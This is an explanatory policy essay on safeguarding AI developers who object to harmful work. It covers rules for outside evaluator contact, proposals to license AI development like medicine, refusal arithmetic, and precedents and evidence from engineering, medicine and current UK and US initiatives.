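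In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out in writing how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They called the freedom to work with outside experts under well-defined procedures "itself an essential safety mechanism." The condition for speaking up shows why they might consider such rules so important. Suppose telling an evaluator raises a researcher's chance of changing the decision from 2% to 10%. If vague rules mean that the conversation itself could get her dismissed, and the added risk is 40%, she has to value preventing the harm at $6.5 million to speak up. If clear rules cut the added risk to 5%, the figure falls to $1.25 million. The same evaluator would therefore hear about many more problems under clear rules.

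Useful rules on outside contact would list the organisations staff may talk to and the material they may not share. They would also name someone who answers questions the same day, and make a warning the normal response to a first honest mistake. A log of meetings would help the company identify a real leak and help an employee show that a conversation was authorised. Managers could also use the log to see who had been talking to evaluators, so the company should keep it from those who set these employees' pay.

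The pilot will be easier to check than most of the companies' promises. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what Transluce's staff plan to assess, what they expect to publish and the conditions they will work under. Readers can compare the final report with that plan and ask OpenAI about anything missing.

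## Would a licensed profession solve the problem?

A company can later close a reporting channel it opened or stop inviting outside evaluators. Strümke and colleagues propose making AI development a licensed profession, modelled on medicine, to give developers a protection that no single employer controls.

Their scheme begins with an agreement on core values for all AI developers. Governments would require a licence for anyone developing medium- or high-risk systems, using risk categories like those the European Commission had proposed for the AI Act. National organisations would keep registers of developers, and their members would write and update a binding code. A developer who broke the code could lose the licence and the right to do this work for any employer.

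Strümke and her co-authors want the law to create the profession but leave the content of the professional code to its members. They think legislation usually comes after the harm is done, and that banning everything that could be misused would hurt small companies most. They still consider regulation necessary for problems a code can't address.

Licensing is meant to weaken the manager's threat to replace the developers of the hiring tool. Every qualified replacement would be bound by the same professional code and could lose their licence for breaking it. The company would have to fix the tool, abandon it or persuade the profession that the code allows it.

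The profession becomes a second principal that can punish a developer for obeying the employer. The developer in the earlier example expected to lose $350,000 by objecting. Suppose that losing the licence would cost $4 million in future earnings. Even a developer who cared nothing for the applicants would then do better to object if going along carried more than about a 9% chance of losing the licence. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss from going along is $40,000, far less than the $350,000 lost by objecting.

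Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, sets out a more detailed plan for the United States. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice, and she wants AI engineers to be able to refuse orders on the same grounds. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to issue such orders. Engineers could also take their licences to a rival or a new company. Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, that engineers could dissent from an order "without having to resign".

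### How many developers would have to refuse?

Under the refusal formula, a task that one person can do goes ahead unless every candidate refuses. The table adds candidates without a licence, perhaps because they work abroad, each with a 50% chance of refusing.

| Licensed candidates | Chance that each refuses | Unlicensed candidates | Chance the work goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 0 | 5% |
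| 50 | 99% | 0 | 39% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 99% | 3 | 88% |

In the earlier example, with five candidates and no code, the work went ahead 97% of the time. A code that nearly everyone follows therefore makes the work much less likely to go ahead in a small specialism. In a larger field, the code needs almost perfect compliance, and a single unlicensed candidate undoes most of the benefit.

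The formula again leaves out teamwork and colleagues' influence on one another, both of which could make the work easier to stop. But an employer looking for someone to violate the professional code doesn't have to search at random, because the few who are willing may apply.

A company could also move the project to a country without licences, or give some of the work to AI agents, which have no licence to lose. Sharma told Gosier that American companies would not slow down unless competitor countries did too, since comparably powerful models were coming out of China. A country could partly address this by requiring a licensed developer's signature on every high-risk system sold there, wherever its developers work. That would protect the country's job applicants from a discriminatory hiring tool, but it would not cover a dangerous model that stays inside a foreign laboratory.

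### Who would need a licence?

Strümke and her colleagues accept that there is no settled definition of an AI developer. Teams include members of other professions and people who belong to none. The researchers argue that no stable solution is possible as long as companies can claim that their employees are not AI developers, which is a good reason to want a definition but doesn't provide one.

Sharma would leave the definition of AI engineering to a federal licensing board. Training a model would certainly count, but the board would have to decide whether collecting data and testing models do too. The pathogen researcher tests models, so the profession's protections might not cover her.

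Sharma would also exempt work in research labs and open-source communities, because that work doesn't produce systems for the public. She points out that doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. The argument is weaker for AI, because an experimental model can do damage before anyone releases it, as the Hugging Face hack showed.

Civil engineering offers a narrower approach. In 1981, walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part of the design. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma suggests the same rule for whoever gives final approval to an AI product.

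If the law licensed only those people, it wouldn't need to define every other job in AI. A company with five authorised signatories would also be in the first row of the table instead of the second. But the company would choose the five, and might prefer people who rarely object.

Engineering also shows that a licensing law can easily miss people who work for large companies. Every US state licenses engineers, but most exempt those who work on a manufacturer's own products and don't sell their services to the public. Manufacturers can defend this exemption by arguing that they already test their products and pay for the damage if one fails. Most developers at AI companies are in the same position, so a licensing law copied from engineering would exempt them too.

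Attempts to license software engineers have gone badly. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license them, but the licence was unpopular with practitioners, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the field's main professional bodies, opposed licensing as "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable. A national licensing exam opened in 2013 and closed in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. People who could get the same jobs without a licence had little use for one, which is why Strümke and Sharma both want their proposed licences to be compulsory.

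### Who would write the code?

Several organisations could publish rival codes, and a company could then choose the most convenient. Large companies could also support a professional body to influence what it writes. Strümke and colleagues raise both problems and reply that these are conditions to change rather than reasons to give up. A law that recognises one code would solve the first problem but might worsen the second, because a company would have only one organisation to win over.

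A profession can also serve its own members at the public's expense. Sharma acknowledges that doctors have used their control of licensing boards to limit entry to medicine, which makes care harder to get. She would give practising engineers no more than half the seats on the board and let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards.

Employers can also reasonably worry that a mistaken rule in a compulsory code would stop a useful product everywhere the code applied. If a single company wrongly rejects the product, its rivals can still offer it. In one of Sharma's examples, the profession decides that releasing highly capable models for anyone to download is against the public interest, and Meta can no longer make its engineers do it. Many researchers think such releases spread the benefits of AI and make it easier to study. If they are right, universal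 compliance with the code would do harm.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that AI developers could agree on useful rules. He counted at least 84 published statements of AI ethics, which had converged on principles much like those of medicine. But AI development lacks medicine's common aim and duties to patients, long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional penalties. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get well, but the makers of a hiring tool serve an employer who wants speed and applicants who want a fair chance, and the employer and applicants can sincerely disagree about what "fair" means.

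A good code could still settle part of the hiring-tool case. Even without defining fairness, it could require developers to test for discrimination, record the results and show them to the buyer. In the pathogen case, it could require a trial with the filter switched on.

It would be much harder to write a code that settles whether the researcher's 10% estimate of danger should stop a release when her manager's estimate is 1%. Sharma would judge engineers by "customary care", the standard courts apply to doctors, under which a minority opinion isn't malpractice if responsible experts support it. This standard would protect the researcher if she refused to work on the release, but also a colleague who took over her work in the honest belief that the model was safe. The threat to replace her would therefore keep much of its force in the disputes where experts disagree most.

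### Does a code change what developers do?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the effect of a code by asking 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM's code of ethics was the backbone, and saw a short version of it.

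Everyone then chose what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on questions real developers had posted online. One involved taking confidential data home to finish a job. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any situation, among either students or professionals.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the scenario about a duty to report, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose one particular answer, compared with 59% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and none stood to lose anything by ignoring the code.

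A news story seemed to have more influence than the code. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced their emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, and the other students were significantly more willing to do so. Those 19 may have been more interested in ethics, or may have recognised the question and known which answer looked bad.

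Strümke and her colleagues could reply that the experiment tested a code without a licence, a kind of code they don't expect to work either. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies that supports them. It found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless organisations made it part of their culture and enforced it.

Enforcement is weak even in medicine, however. Sharma describes state medical boards as too short of money and staff to monitor doctors properly. If an AI licensing board were no better, a developer's chance of losing the licence might stay well below the 9% needed in the earlier example.

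### How well does a licence protect doctors?

Strümke and colleagues write that medicine's public code lets doctors refuse unethical conduct "without the fear of repercussions", though they add that the system isn't foolproof. Doctors who have spoken up have had less encouraging experiences.

In the early 1990s Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, raised concerns about how many children were dying after heart surgery there. The operations continued for years, and Bolsin moved to Australia, saying he could no longer get work in Britain. In 1998 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found two surgeons and the hospital's former chief executive guilty of serious professional misconduct. All three were doctors and had been under the same professional duties as Bolsin throughout, but the regulator acted only after the deaths had become a public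 scandal.

Research on medical staff is mixed. The 32 cancer doctors and nurses interviewed for *Trade-offs between voice and silence* (2014) generally felt comfortable raising concerns, but described many reasons for keeping quiet. They talked mostly about medication errors and lapses in hygiene, which are easier to mention than a decision that makes the hospital money. Anderson, Stephens and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, call the rate at which doctors report incidents alarmingly low, but their own survey covered only 39 surgeons at one centre.

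A profession's disciplinary system can also be misused against its members. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a 2025 survey of physicians, examined a process that hospitals use to review a doctor's competence. One respondent said he avoided patients at moderate or high risk. Another wrote, "I reported and was fired", and claimed that the hospital was protecting a well-funded colleague. These are individual complaints, and the survey can't show how common such treatment is.

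AI developers could face the same danger. When OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, it could also have reported them to a licensing board if their profession had a code with a duty of confidentiality, as medicine does. If the board had decided wrongly, the researchers would have lost their careers instead of one job. But a board could also hear both sides and examine documents that the public never sees, so an unfairly dismissed developer might be able to prove that the dismissal was unfair.

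### Has anyone started to license AI developers?

As of early December 2026, no government seems to have made AI development a licensed profession. The strongest support for the idea has come from BCS, the British professional body for computing. According to UKAuthority, BCS called for both licences in high-stakes AI roles and safe channels for whistleblowers, so it evidently did not expect a licence alone to protect objectors.

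In October 2025 BCS proposed a public register for people in high-impact AI roles. Its *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report* cites a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 adults, 82% of whom thought professionals in such roles should have to register and meet independent standards. Only half said an independent body such as BCS should be in charge of the standards. BCS would gain members and influence from a register, and the survey apparently didn't ask people to weigh the drawbacks of one.

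The British government has begun with the people who check AI systems. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, set out plans for a voluntary code of ethics for them, followed by possible certification or registration. BCS chairs the group doing this work. The industry association techUK leads its advisory group for companies (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). Companies know what an evaluator needs to see, but they also have an interest in undemanding standards. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) observes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession meant to carry them out doesn't exist yet.

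Other American proposals would license companies. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill under which a state would license a company to diagnose and treat patients through AI. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. Because the licence would belong to the company, its engineers would gain no right to refuse an order. Sharma also argues that licensing companies instead of people would keep talent at the largest companies.

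The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, comes closer to regulating individuals. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), companies would need government permission to work on advanced AI, and employees involved in serious violations could be banned from the industry for ten years. The ban would have much the same effect as losing a licence. It would give developers a strong reason to refuse illegal work, but it would not protect them if they objected to lawful work.

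Sharma herself doesn't expect a law to create the profession quickly. She told Gosier that it would have to grow out of places where engineers from different companies can meet and share what they know. Confidentiality agreements would limit what those engineers could tell one another.
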